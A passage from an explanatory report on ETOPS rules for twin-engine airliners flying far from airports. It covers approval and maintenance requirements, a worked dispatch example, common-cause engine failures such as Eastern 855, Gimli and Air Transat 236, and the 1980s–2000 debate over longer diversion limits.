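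The current US regulation, the FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121*, requires an airline to show before approval that it can keep its engines reliable enough for ETOPS, and to monitor them afterward.

### Experience as the first qualification

Under the 1988 circular, an airline normally qualified for longer diversion times by flying the same airplane-engine combination on less demanding routes. The 2007 rule added requirements for limits beyond 180 minutes.

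| Diversion time | Experience the airline normally needs |
|---|---|
| 75 minutes | Little or none |
| 120 minutes | 12 months with the combination |
| 180 minutes | 12 more months, flying at 120 minutes |
| 240 minutes | Approval for 180 minutes, with no minimum period |
| Beyond 240 minutes | 24 months at 180 minutes or more, including 12 at 240 |

The FAA could shorten these periods for an airline that knew a related engine well from another aircraft. It could lengthen them if the aircraft had made unusually few takeoffs or had not yet been through heavy maintenance, when mechanics take much of it apart. A year without heavy maintenance provides little evidence of how well the airline's mechanics can reassemble the aircraft.

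### Accelerated and simulated ETOPS

The two-year wait applied even to an airline that already flew another twin at 180 minutes, or already flew the same route with a four-engine aircraft. It would also have made Boeing's early approval for the 777 almost useless, since no airline can have two years' experience with a new aircraft.

An airline with no suitable routes for the shorter limits could simulate ETOPS by treating ordinary flights as ETOPS flights. Its mechanics carried out the extra checks and its dispatchers planned for diversions, even though an airport was always close. The airline then used the results in its application for 180-minute approval.

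Accelerated ETOPS allowed an airline to start ETOPS flights without any experience of the airframe-engine combination if it could show that its procedures worked. Boeing dates the first draft of this policy to 1994. In *Proposed Appendix 7, Reduction of Operator's Inservice Experience Requirement* (1995), published in the month the 777 entered service, the FAA reasoned that earlier experience with a combination did not necessarily make ETOPS flights much safer, and that an airline's commitment to reliable procedures mattered far more.

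The notice gives no figures for this comparison. The FAA presumably let airlines start early when it already trusted their preparations, so their success doesn't show that experience is unimportant for a less capable airline.

To replace the missing experience, an airline had to "prove" each procedure. It had to write down the steps, assign responsibility for them, choose how and for how long to measure success, and keep monitoring the results. It could try a procedure on a different aircraft, even one with four engines, and then show how it would get equivalent results on the new twin. If the FAA found the plan adequate, documents and analysis could be enough without a trial on any aircraft.

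The airline applied six months before its first ETOPS flight instead of the usual 60 days. The airline and the FAA then worked through a series of "review gates", each with a list of procedures to validate. These reviews normally continued until six months after flights began. By 2008, according to the FAA, airlines had obtained most of their recent approvals this way. Even a newly founded airline can apply, but its validation is more demanding, and it has to perform like an experienced ETOPS operator from its first day.

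### Keeping faults from reaching the ocean

The FAA's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* requires an airline that flies twins on ETOPS routes to add several duties to its ordinary maintenance program for each airplane-engine combination. When the FAA extended other ETOPS rules to three- and four-engine aircraft in 2007, it left out the maintenance duties because it accepted that those aircraft had enough spare engines.

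The pre-departure service check is meant to stop an aircraft from leaving on an ETOPS flight with a fault in a system it would need for a diversion. A mechanic with ETOPS training does the check, usually no more than two to four hours before the flight. The mechanic inspects the aircraft inside and out, reviews its maintenance records, checks the oil in both engines and the auxiliary power unit, and signs for the work. The FAA stresses oil because some airlines with ETOPS approval had engine shutdowns and diversions after staff serviced fluids badly or overlooked high consumption.

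Airlines have to track oil consumption continuously, including on short flights, because a full oil tank doesn't rule out a leak. If nobody recorded earlier top-ups, a mechanic who adds oil before departure can't tell whether it replaces normal use over several flights or a sudden loss on the last one.

Airlines use engine-condition monitoring to detect slower deterioration. The FAA recommends analyzing readings such as exhaust temperature and rotor speed at least every five days. A worn engine may stay within its limits on a normal flight but exceed them during a long diversion, when it has to work harder and supply more of the aircraft's electricity and ice protection. The monitoring should identify that engine in time to repair it.

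Repairs can fail or introduce new faults. The airline must confirm that a repair to an important system worked before the aircraft passes the ETOPS entry point, where the route first goes more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport. A test on the ground is normally enough. But if mechanics replace a part that affects whether the auxiliary power unit can start at high altitude, the crew may have to try starting it in flight after two hours in the cold, which they can do with passengers on board.

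An aircraft departing from an island may reach the entry point after only an hour. In that case, the FAA lets the crew take off with the unit already running and do the cold-start test near the end of the flight.

Parts control requires the airline to check borrowed and repaired parts before an aircraft flies with them. Airlines borrow parts and share pools of spares, and a part acceptable for ordinary flights may lack a modification that the CMP document requires for ETOPS.

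The limit on dual maintenance, meaning the same or similar work on both engines during one visit, is intended to stop one person's mistake from disabling both. For example, airlines should avoid changing both oil filters during one visit, or replacing a generator on one engine and a hydraulic pump on the other. In 1983, mechanics made the same mistake on all three engines of Eastern Airlines Flight 855.

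Chiles (2007), in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, describes the limit as a ban on one technician doing the same task on both engines. The rule allows exceptions when the airline can't avoid the work. Two qualified people can each take one engine, or one can work on both under another's direct supervision. In either case, a qualified person has to test the result.

The FAA had to correct the wording of this rule. In *Air carrier certification and operations*, it explained that the original text would have forced airlines to schedule a separate maintenance visit for each important system. The original text also allowed exceptions only in unforeseen circumstances, so scheduled work could never qualify.

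### A flight from Los Angeles to Tahiti

Chiles maps a flight from Los Angeles to Tahiti by a twin-engine aircraft with a 180-minute limit. The direct route goes too far from any adequate airport, so the aircraft has to fly closer to Hilo, Hawaii, which adds 240 nautical miles. The details below are invented but follow the FAA's rules.

The dispatcher first checks that the whole route stays within 180 minutes of adequate airports and that the aircraft's cargo fire suppression lasts at least 195 minutes. The dispatcher then finds the most critical point on the route, often where two alternate airports are the same flying time away, and works out the fuel needed to divert from there after an engine failure, a loss of cabin pressure, or both at once. The aircraft must carry enough fuel for whichever case needs the most.

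Flying on after a loss of cabin pressure uses a lot of fuel because the crew has to descend, typically to 10,000 feet, where jet engines are much less efficient. The dispatcher also allows fuel for ice, 15 minutes of circling at the alternate airport, and an approach and landing.

Airlines used to add 5% to the diversion fuel in case the wind forecast was wrong. Since 2007 they have been able to add 5% to the forecast wind speed instead. If an aircraft flies at 400 knots into a forecast 50-knot headwind, the dispatcher plans for 52.5 knots, which lengthens the diversion time by only about 0.7%.

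The dispatcher then checks the forecast at Hilo for the whole period in which the aircraft might land there. Suppose the airport has one usable approach, on which pilots may descend to 200 feet before they have to see the runway. For planning, the forecast cloud base must be at least 600 feet, and the forecast visibility must be at least a mile more than the landing minimum. This leaves room for the weather to get worse before the aircraft arrives.

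Hilo also needs firefighters and equipment that meet category 4 on ICAO's scale. Fire engines from a nearby town count if they can be in place when the aircraft lands. For a diversion limit above 180 minutes, the aircraft would also have to stay close enough to an airport with category 7 cover to reach it within that limit.

Meanwhile, a mechanic in Los Angeles finds that the left engine has used more oil than usual. The airline's central maintenance office holds the aircraft while the mechanic repairs a leaking connection, runs the engine and checks that the leak has stopped. If the right engine needed the same repair, a second mechanic would normally do it. The dispatcher lists the alternate airports and the 180-minute limit in the flight's release. The captain, who shares responsibility for the decision to go, accepts the release.

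The crew and dispatcher check the alternates again before the aircraft reaches the entry point, about an hour after takeoff. By then, the forecast only has to meet the normal landing minimum. If Hilo's forecast is below that minimum, they must find another alternate within the limit before continuing. If the weather deteriorates after the entry point, the crew doesn't have to turn back, because continuing may be safer.

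### Validation and withdrawal

Before approving an airline, FAA inspectors watch it fly one or more of the routes it wants to use. The airline must also show that its crew can handle losing one engine and normal electrical power together, or a more serious condition. It can do this in a simulator beforehand. The FAA may require a real diversion, and it may let the airline carry paying passengers on these validation flights under a temporary permit.

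A validation flight can show whether mechanics, dispatchers and pilots work together as the manuals describe. But the staff know that inspectors are watching, and one flight can't show how consistently they will follow the procedures in ordinary service.

After approval, the airline has 96 hours to report any engine shutdown on its ETOPS aircraft, even on a short flight. It must also report lesser problems, such as an engine that changes thrust without a command. The airline and its local FAA office have to investigate possible common causes or systemic errors if its 12-month shutdown rate exceeds these levels:

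| Approved diversion time | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| More than 120 and up to 180 minutes, and 207 minutes in the North Pacific | 0.03 |
| All other limits above 180 minutes | 0.02 |

The airline has 30 days to submit its findings, although it may need longer to identify the cause.

The trigger is a weak test for a small airline. The FAA's example fleet of ten twins flies 73,000 engine-hours a year and, with a 180-minute limit, reaches the trigger only at the third shutdown. If the airline's true rate is 0.01, it has only about a 4% chance of three or more shutdowns in a year. If poor maintenance triples the rate to 0.03, the chance is still only about 37%, so the trigger would probably miss the problem that year.

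The FAA can shorten or revoke an airline's approval when engine shutdowns share a cause in the airline's own program, but not for a high shutdown rate alone. The FAA's local office can impose restrictions when it finds a serious deficiency in how the airline conducts ETOPS flights or a significant worsening trend, without waiting for the shutdown rate to pass a threshold. When the design is at fault, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive that withdraws ETOPS approval or makes it conditional on repairs.

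### What procedures show and what they miss

Checks of procedures produce evidence much faster than engine shutdowns do, because an airline might go a whole year without a shutdown. For example, airlines whose auxiliary power units normally stay off during the ETOPS part of a flight have to test periodically whether each one starts in the air. If fewer than 95% of starts succeed over 12 months, the FAA expects an investigation. Suppose an airline makes 200 attempts in a year and 20 fail. If its true success rate were 95%, the chance of 20 or more failures would be below 1%.

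Inspectors can also see risks that haven't yet caused a failure. An airline whose mechanics routinely change the oil filters on both engines together may have a clean record for years, but an inspector can notice the practice in one visit. This matters most for common-cause failures, because no airline could collect enough shutdowns to measure how often such failures happen.

A completed check is evidence of safety only if it measures the right thing and is done properly. The start test doesn't require the auxiliary power unit to supply electricity, so a unit could pass and still fail to carry the load in an emergency. A mechanic's signature shows only that the mechanic reported finishing a task. The reported oil-servicing errors happened at airlines whose ETOPS programs regulators had already approved. The risk that checks become mere paperwork is greatest in accelerated approval, where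 an airline may prove some procedures largely through documents.

Shutdown records are a partial check on the paperwork. If engines keep failing while every form is in order, either people aren't following the procedures or the procedures don't address the cause. The FAA expects airlines to revise their procedures in response to such events, and the review gates that remain after the first flights let it check whether they do.

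An airline can comply with the dual-maintenance limit and still run the risk it is meant to reduce. The FAA doesn't class adding oil as maintenance, so the limit doesn't stop one person from adding oil to both engines. The FAA encourages airlines to use two people, but accepts that many don't have the staff to do so everywhere they fly.

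## Incidents in which one cause threatened every engine

An oil leak normally disables only one engine. When the same mistake causes a leak on every engine, the spare engines add little protection, and multiplying their individual failure rates no longer gives the risk of losing them all. Such a mistake caused leaks on every engine of Eastern Airlines Flight 855 on May 5, 1983. On later flights, the shared cause was fuel, ice, a chemical or volcanic ash.

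### Three engines without seals

Flight 855 was a three-engine Lockheed L-1011 flying from Miami to Nassau with 172 people on board. During the descent, the crew saw low oil pressure in the center engine, shut it down and turned back to Miami. The gauges for the other two engines then showed that they were losing oil too. The crew told controllers that the gauges were probably wrong, because the chance of all three engines running out of oil was almost nil.

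Both remaining engines had stopped within about 20 minutes of the first warning. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 feet while the passengers prepared for a landing in the sea. The crew then restarted the center engine, which they had shut down before it was badly damaged, and landed in Miami with no injuries.

The crew had relied on the same assumption as the risk formulas, that engines fail only for separate reasons. If that were true, three faulty readings would indeed have been more likely than three dry engines.

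The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the leaks to maintenance the night before. Two mechanics had replaced a chip detector on each engine, a magnetic plug that collects metal particles from the oil as a sign of wear. They usually got detectors with the necessary rubber seals already on, but that night they used a stockroom that supplied them without seals. They installed all three without seals, turned the engines over briefly with the starter and saw no leak.

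The board blamed the mechanics for not following the written procedure and their supervisors for not enforcing it. It also blamed Eastern's management for not acting effectively after the same kind of mistake had caused earlier engine shutdowns. Each of those shutdowns affected only one engine and looked like any other in the statistics, so only its cause showed that the next one might affect all three engines.

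The FAA's 2003 list of ways to prevent such failures began with a ban on one person working on several engines at the same time, which became the limit on dual maintenance. That limit might not have protected Flight 855. One mechanic had worked on the two wing engines and another on the tail engine, and both made the same assumption about parts from the same stockroom. A longer engine run after the work would have been a better safeguard, because it would have shown the oil leaking.

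The 2007 ETOPS rule also addressed oil loss through design by requiring engines for new ETOPS aircraft to have oil tanks that don't lose a dangerous amount of oil if someone fits the cap badly. This protects against the same mistake being repeated on each engine, whoever makes it. But the FAA exempted twins that already had a type certificate (the basic approval of an aircraft design) when they sought approval for up to 180 minutes.

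### Two twins that ran out of fuel

Eleven weeks after Flight 855, a Boeing 767 operating as Air Canada Flight 143 ran out of fuel at 41,000 feet between Montreal and Edmonton. Its fuel gauges were blank. The gauge system had two channels so that one could take over if the other failed, but a bad solder joint in one could disable the whole display. A technician had found that switching off the faulty channel brought the gauges back. Another technician later switched it back on for a test and left it on.

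The ground crew therefore measured the fuel with sticks, which gave its volume in liters. The flight needed 22,300 kilograms of fuel, and the 767 was Air Canada's first aircraft to use kilograms. To convert, the staff multiplied the liters by 1.77, the number of pounds in a liter of fuel, instead of about 0.8, the number of kilograms.

- The tanks held 7,682 liters. Multiplying by 1.77 gave 13,597, which the staff took to be kilograms.
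- That left 8,703 "kilograms" to add. Dividing by 1.77 gave about 4,900 liters.
- The aircraft left with about 12,600 liters, or roughly 10,100 kilograms, less than half of what it needed.

A second measurement, at a stop in Ottawa, used the same wrong factor, so it appeared to confirm the first. The crew had also entered the intended fuel load into the flight computer, which subtracted the fuel burned from that figure and so showed plenty left.

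Both engines stopped within minutes of each other. A small wind-driven turbine that drops into the airflow supplied enough hydraulic power to steer. The pilots glided to a former air force base at Gimli, Manitoba, part of which had become a racetrack, and landed with only minor injuries on board. A public inquiry under Justice George Lockwood found faults in Air Canada's training and organization as well as in the crew's decisions. The 767 had no flight engineer, and the airline had not made clear who was now responsible for the fuel calculation.

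Air Transat Flight 236, an Airbus A330 from Toronto to Lisbon, ran out of fuel over the Atlantic on August 24, 2001, although it had taken off with more than enough. Days earlier, mechanics had replaced the right engine with one built to an older standard and fitted it with some parts from the newer standard. The mechanic in charge could not open the service bulletin that explained the difference. The mismatched parts left a fuel pipe touching a hydraulic pipe, and the two rubbed until the fuel pipe cracked.

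At that point, the fault affected only one engine. The leak drained fuel from the right side of the aircraft, and the crew got a warning that the two sides were out of balance. Working from memory rather than the written checklist, which included a caution about leaks, they opened a crossfeed valve to let the right engine draw on the left tanks. This is the normal remedy for an imbalance, but because of the leak, it sent the left engine's fuel overboard too.

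The right engine stopped about 150 nautical miles from Lajes air base in the Azores, and the left one stopped 13 minutes later, 65 miles out. The aircraft glided for about 19 minutes and landed at Lajes. Of the 306 people on board, 18 were injured, two seriously. Portuguese investigators found that the crew had not recognized the fuel leak or followed the leak procedure.

Designers had kept the two fuel supplies separate to contain this kind of fault. The valve could connect them because an aircraft on one engine may need the fuel from both sides, but it also allowed a fault on one side to affect the other. French and US regulators ordered airlines to revise the flight manuals so that crews would rule out a leak before opening the valve. Airbus also added a warning that compares the fuel remaining with what the engines should have used.

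The FAA cited both glides in the 2007 rule, without naming the airlines, and called the two crews' safe landings "extremely lucky". Both aircraft types carried passengers on long US routes, so the FAA thought the same thing could have happened to a US airline. The rule requires an alert when the fuel available to the engines falls below what the flight needs to reach its destination. The alert must come while enough fuel remains for a safe diversion, and must account for leaks and for fuel stranded in the wrong tank.

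The FAA wrote that the alert would prevent low fuel from causing accidents on ETOPS flights. That seems right for a case like Air Transat's, where the gauges were working and the crew had about an hour and a half between the start of the leak and the first engine failure. At Gimli, an alert would have helped only if it measured the fuel independently, because one that relied on the blank gauges or on the figure in the flight computer would not have gone off. The requirement also had the same exemption as the oil tank rule, so existing 767s and A330s could keep flying up to 180 minutes from an airport without the alert.

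### Ice, biocide and ash

On January 17, 2008, British Airways Flight 38, a Boeing 777 from Beijing, was about two miles from the runway at London Heathrow when its engines failed to respond to a demand for more thrust. The right engine lost power first, and the left followed seconds later. The aircraft landed about 330 meters short of the runway. One passenger was seriously injured, and nobody died.

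Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch took two years to reach its final explanation. Jet fuel always contains a little water. During the long, cold flight across Siberia, ice built up inside the fuel pipes while fuel was flowing slowly to the engines. When the engines needed more fuel on the approach, the ice broke loose and blocked the heat exchangers that use hot engine oil to warm the fuel. The ice collected on the small tubes that stuck out from the face of each exchanger.

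The fuel met its specification and never got cold enough to freeze. The fuel system met the certification rules, which did not cover a sudden release of ice because nobody had recognized it as a danger. The two engines had separate fuel supplies, but the fuel in both was similar and had been exposed to the same cold, and the two heat exchangers had the same design.

Ten months later, one engine of a Delta 777 with the same type of heat exchanger similarly lost power over Montana and then recovered. Regulators first required crews to run the engines at high thrust for a few seconds at certain points, to clear ice before it could build up. Rolls-Royce then redesigned the exchanger so that the tubes no longer protruded, and regulators required the new part.

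DeSantis wrote in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger ETOPS was meant to address. He left out Flight 38 partly because it crashed during landing, which is not an ETOPS part of a flight. That exclusion is fair if the question is whether the aircraft was too far from an airport. But the ice had formed in cruise, and if it had come loose then, the same cause would have produced a failure earlier in the flight.

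Two later incidents began with biocide, a chemical that kills microbes in fuel tanks. In March 2019, soon after a biocide treatment, both engines of a Jetstar Boeing 787 briefly dropped below idle, one after the other, as the plane descended toward Osaka. It landed safely. The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the problem to salts from the biocide, which had settled on parts that control fuel flow.

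In February 2020, a Titan Airways Airbus A321 took off from London Gatwick on a short positioning flight. At about 500 feet, the left engine began to surge, with loud bangs and flames, and the crew then got a warning about the right engine. Both engines ran more steadily at reduced thrust, and the crew landed back at Gatwick after 11 minutes. British investigators found that maintenance staff had put 38 times the recommended concentration of biocide into the fuel tanks. The person who worked out the dose had misunderstood the unit, parts per million.

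As at Gimli, a single conversion error affected both engines through the fuel. The limit on dual maintenance is meant for hands-on work, but a fuel treatment affects both engines without anyone touching them. The manufacturer of the biocide, sold as Kathon FP 1.5, stopped supporting its use in aviation fuel in March 2020, and regulators advised airlines to stop using it.

Volcanic ash can stop all of an aircraft's engines at once because it melts inside them, then hardens on the turbines and blocks the airflow. A British Airways 747 lost all four engines this way over Indonesia in 1982, as did a KLM 747 over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted enough engines to land safely. Governments then set up a worldwide network of centers that warn airlines where ash is drifting, because the only reliable protection is to stay out of the cloud.

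### Air India Flight 171

On June 12, 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787-8 bound for London Gatwick, crashed shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground (Mohanty, 2026, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*). One passenger survived.

The aircraft had only just left the runway, so no limit on diversion time could have made a difference. The crash is relevant here only because both engines lost thrust at almost the same time.

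India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month later. According to OPB's *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off* (2025), the report found that the aircraft was properly configured and lifted off normally. About three seconds after liftoff, the two engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" within a second of each other. In the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he did not. About ten seconds later the switches moved back to "run". Both engines relit, and one had begun to recover, but the aircraft was too low.

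The report did not explain how or why the switches moved. Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026) reports that the bureau said on the first anniversary that it had meant the report only to set out facts, not to assign blame. On November 18, 2026, the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stages and asked for two to three more weeks. The final report was not yet public.

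In July 2026, a minister told India's parliament that Boeing had examined a 787 fuel control switch in detail and found nothing abnormal. The examination followed a pilot's report of a possible defect after a flight from London to Bengaluru that February, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026). It does not settle what happened on Flight 171.

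Two unrelated faults could hardly have caused both engines to lose fuel within one second of each other. The official findings so far don't show whether the shared cause was a human action or a technical fault, so they don't yet point to a change in rules or design.

### How a small share can dominate the risk

Reliability engineers describe shared causes with a beta factor, a method first developed for nuclear power plants. The factor, β, is the share of one component's failures that come from a cause that also disables the others. If r is an engine's shutdown rate per hour, shared causes stop both engines of a twin at a rate of

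β × r

per flight hour.

Suppose that engines shut down 0.01 times per 1,000 hours, and that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also shuts down the other engine. In 100 million flight hours, a fleet of twins accumulates 200 million engine-hours and has 2,000 shutdowns. Two of those shutdowns share a cause and make up one double failure, a rate of ten per billion flight hours. The estimate for independent failures, in EASA's example of a 20-hour flight with a ten-hour diversion, was about one per billion, so shared causes would produce about ten times as many double failures.

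The table shows what happens as engines improve, with β held at 1 in 1,000 and the same flight.

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Independent double failures per billion flight hours | Double failures from shared causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 5 | 5.25 |

The risk of losing both engines to independent failures falls with the square of the shutdown rate, but the risk of losing them to a shared cause falls only in proportion to it. As engines improve, shared causes therefore account for more of the remaining risk. At a rate of 0.01, independent failures would be the larger part only if β were below 1 in 10,000.

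More engines don't help much either. In the simplified calculation for four-engine aircraft, independent failures almost never stop all four engines, but a shared cause still does so about ten times per billion hours, so the total falls only from 11 to 10. This is an extreme case, since some shared causes would leave one of the four engines running.

The formula for shared causes also leaves out diversion time. An airliner at cruising altitude can glide roughly 100 nautical miles, and a twin under the old 60-minute rule could already be 400 miles from an airport. If both engines stop at once over the ocean, the flight is in nearly as much danger 60 minutes from an airport as it is at 180. But a closer airport helps when the cause acts slowly. If Flight 236 had been half an hour nearer to Lajes when the leak began, it could have landed with an engine running.

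The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption for this example, but the result fits the FAA's 2003 view that shared causes, cascading failures and fuel exhaustion are the "biggest threat" to long flights.

The agency gave common-cause and cascading failures one list of sources:

- design faults in hardware or software
- weather, lightning, volcanic ash, birds and strong radio transmissions
- maintenance on more than one engine at the same time
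- contaminated fuel

It treated fuel exhaustion separately and attributed it to loading errors, in-flight mismanagement of the fuel system, and misleading gauges or loading procedures. It described misleading procedures as especially dangerous when an aircraft departs with equipment the airline already knows is broken, as Flight 143 did.

Besides separating work on the engines, its remedies include cautious fuel loading, engines that can take in heavy rain and hail, and monitoring that finds a worn engine before the aircraft has to rely on it alone. These remedies come from experience, and the FAA acknowledged this by describing its strategies as aimed at "known sources". Contaminated fuel was on the list 16 years before the Jetstar incident. The release of ice that cut Flight 38's thrust fits only the broad headings of weather or a design fault, and neither would have led an engineer in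 2003 to check the face of a heat exchanger.

### Cases without a denominator

Investigation reports explain how redundancy failed, but we can't estimate β from them because they cover only flights on which something went badly wrong. Nobody knows how many times mechanics have forgotten a seal on only one engine, or how many wrong fuel calculations a second person has caught. Without those numbers, seven or eight striking cases are compatible with a large risk or a very small one.

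In 2008 the British investigators of Flight 38 described its double loss of thrust as the first such event in 6.5 million flight hours. Taken at face value, that is about 150 per billion hours, 15 times the figure in the example above. But with a single event, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 860 per billion. The rate also depends on which hours are counted. It would be far lower if they included every airliner with a heat exchanger, and far higher if they included only flights as cold as Flight 38 with the same pattern of fuel flow. A rate calculated because an accident has just happened is also likely to be too high, and this one no longer described the fleet once Rolls-Royce had changed the heat exchanger.

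Flight 38's engines kept running but produced too little thrust, so under the FAA's definition the event would not have counted toward the shutdown rate on which the 777's ETOPS approval depended.

Regulators can still learn from a case without knowing how common it is. A missing seal or a protruding tube has a specific remedy, and if that remedy is cheap, it is worth adopting at almost any plausible rate of occurrence. But regulators can't use the incident reports to decide whether the remaining, unidentified causes are rare enough to allow a longer flight, because each report describes a cause that someone has already found.

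## Who argued for and against longer flights, and the rule of 2007

The FAA had to set limits on diversion time although nobody could measure the rarest dangers directly. Most of its figures came from manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions, all of whom stood to gain or lose from the result. DeSantis's history of the dispute isn't neutral either. He thanks contacts at Boeing for their help and draws heavily on a Boeing insider's book for the later years.

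### Boeing's case and the first refusal

In 1980 Boeing asked the FAA to relax the 60-minute rule for twins such as the 767, which it was developing. Lynn Helms, who became head of the FAA in 1981, told Boeing vice president Dick Taylor that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water.

Boeing wanted the change because airlines could make money with a smaller long-range aircraft. DeSantis cites a flight from St. Louis to Paris that cost $56,000 in a 747 with 370 passengers and $30,000 in a 767 with 190. The full 767 cost slightly more per passenger, at $158 against $151, but it was easier to fill. With only 180 people on board, the flight would cost $311 per passenger in the 747 and $167 in the 767. Empty seats saved little fuel, since a 747 flying 70% full still used about 95% of its normal fuel load. With 767s, airlines could offer direct flights between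 cities that would never fill a jumbo jet.

The same comparison gives fuel use of 2,508 gallons for the 747 and 1,078 for the 767. These are probably hourly rates, because they are far too small for an Atlantic crossing. Either way, the 767 used about 16% less fuel per passenger.

By late 1983 Helms was saying that engine reliability was not the chief issue. He described an engine that bursts and damages the aircraft, forcing it down to between 7,000 and 21,000 feet, where icing is worst. The remaining engine would then have to keep the plane flying, remove the ice and power the electrical, hydraulic and electronic systems. A low shutdown rate did not answer this objection, because the objection concerned what happened after a shutdown.

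Taylor answered it in a paper to the Royal Aeronautical Society, proposing extra sources of electrical and hydraulic power, ice protection that worked on one engine, and cargo fire suppression that lasted for the whole diversion. Boeing then tested a 767 with a fourth generator, driven by a hydraulic motor. Helms reportedly changed his mind because of the added generators and fire suppression, shortly before he left the FAA in January 1984.

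Taylor's argument about engines was less complete. He said that a third or fourth engine helped only if two engines failed for separate reasons, and that Air Canada Flight 143 would have run out of fuel with any number of engines. That was true of fuel, but a month after that flight, a United Airlines 767 lost electrical power while descending through thunderstorms, and both engines began to overheat. The crew shut them down, and the plane fell about 4,900 feet before they restarted. The cause was carbon deposits in the engines' nozzles, which could build up in both engines at once.

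In June 1984 Boeing told the new head of the FAA, Donald Engen, that no 767 engine had shut down in cruise and failed to restart that year, compared with six in 1983. At the 1983 rate, there would have been two or three such shutdowns in five months, with about an 8% chance of none. This was some evidence that the engines had improved, but five months was a short record to support a two-hour limit.

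### Competitors, pilots and regulators

Airbus sided with Boeing at first. Its A300 was already crossing oceans under ICAO's 90-minute recommendation, and Airbus wanted ICAO to raise that to 120 minutes. In October 1983, an ICAO study group instead found that the 90-minute figure had no rationale and recommended a threshold of 60 minutes for twins, with special approval beyond that. Airbus objected that its twins had flown safely under the old limit.

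McDonnell Douglas, which had no long-range twin to sell, told the FAA in 1984 that ETOPS was a "totally new risk" and that economic gain could never justify extending the limit too early. Airbus began making similar arguments after 1987, when it launched the A330 and A340. These were essentially two- and four-engine versions of one aircraft, and the four-engine A340 was exempt from the 60-minute rule. In April 1988 a trade journal reported that Airbus feared "one or two dramas" on 180-minute diversions could turn the press and public against twins altogether. The report came out before Boeing had proposed approving the 777 without a service record, although DeSantis presents it as opposition to that idea.

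Each manufacturer's view of the risk matched what it had to sell, and Airbus's view changed when its products did. That doesn't make their arguments wrong. Airbus twins were also flying across the Atlantic, so a disaster would have hurt the company.

Pilots were not selling aircraft, but their own lives were at stake. In 1983, a representative of the British Air Line Pilots Association said that statistics could not outweigh "the philosophic argument". The argument was that a twin that loses an engine becomes a single-engine passenger aircraft, which regulators did not allow even over land. But a three-engine aircraft that loses two engines is in the same position. The two cases differ in how often they happen, so comparing them requires statistics.

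The international pilots' federation was more practical that spring. It would accept longer flights by twins if the engines and systems had proved reliable and the route had good communications, weather reports and rescue services. It wanted the same conditions for aircraft with three or four engines, which the FAA first regulated in this way 24 years later.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority called twin-engine planes "inherently more vulnerable" in 1985 but thought higher standards could make up for it. The FAA reasoned the same way when it approved 120-minute diversions that June.

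The FAA came under more obvious pressure over the next step, to 180 minutes. In 1987 an FAA official said more operating experience was needed, since no airplane-engine combination had reached a million engine-hours. In January 1988 three 767s diverted within four days because of engine trouble, two of them on ETOPS flights. In February the FAA's new head, Allan McArtor, ordered his staff to speed up work on the 180-minute limit and finish by the fall. The magazine Aviation Week & Space Technology wrote that manufacturers had been pressing the agency hard. The FAA issued the limit that December, but added a maximum engine shutdown rate, which its first circular had lacked.

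### The dispute over 27 minutes

According to DeSantis, Boeing and Airbus jointly asked regulators in 1996 to allow more than 180 minutes. By 1999, when the airlines formally requested 207 minutes, Airbus was against it.

The FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS) Operation Approval Criteria* (1999) reprints the request from the Air Transport Association, which represented US airlines. Two pilots' unions also signed it, including the large Air Line Pilots Association. The airlines wanted 15% more diversion time on individual flights across the North Pacific when weather, a volcanic eruption or a temporary closure made the usual airports unavailable. FlightGlobal reported that this sometimes left a gap in airport coverage south of Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula.

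Boeing argued that the longer limit could keep aircraft closer to an airport. An airport must have a better forecast to be chosen as an alternate during planning than it needs for a landing, so an airport can be ruled out in planning and still be usable when the aircraft arrives. To stay within 180 minutes of the airports that qualified, a flight might have to take a longer route, away from several airports where it could have landed. With a limit of 207 minutes, it could fly the direct route and have those airports nearby.

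Boeing added that its twins had made nearly 1.4 million ETOPS flights without a 180-minute diversion. This showed that such long diversions were rare, which nobody doubted, but it also meant that no airline had yet experienced one.

Opponents also made reasonable points. The Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines' pilots, said that only flights between South America and New Zealand needed more than three hours of diversion time, and that bad weather closed the North Pacific alternate airports on only a few days a year. It suspected that the aim was to help Boeing sell 777s as replacements for three- and four-engine aircraft. It also objected to what it saw as an indirect relaxation of weather standards, and joined Airbus in warning that little-used diversion airports might close.

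In its decision, *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000), the FAA first replied that 32 of the 44 commenters were in favor. That is weak evidence of safety, since many of them would benefit. United Airlines provided better evidence by comparing more than a year of forecasts with the weather that followed. At airports within 180 minutes that had failed the planning test, the weather stayed above landing minimums when a diverting flight would have arrived. The longer limit would have helped 10% to 15% of flights, mostly night departures from Japan to the United States.

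United wanted the extension, but others could check its weather data, which supported Boeing's argument about routes. If the nearer airports were closed, the added engine risk would be small. By EASA's formula, going from 180 to 207 minutes on a ten-hour flight raises the risk of two independent engine failures by about 8%.

The FAA rejected the charge about marketing but accepted that the request was too broad, and limited the new allowance to the North Pacific. The airlines themselves had proposed extra conditions for each such flight, including satellite communication, a working auxiliary power unit and a backup power supply for fuel pumps. According to DeSantis, the backup power requirement excluded the 767. The FAA acknowledged that some aircraft already flying ETOPS would not qualify, but the 777 did. The conditions therefore both made the flights safer and favored Boeing's newest twin.

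Airbus and several pilots' groups argued that the FAA should put a policy this important in regulations, rather than only in circulars and policy letters. The FAA agreed and promised to review the rules for all long-range aircraft, regardless of how many engines they had.

### A committee of more than 50

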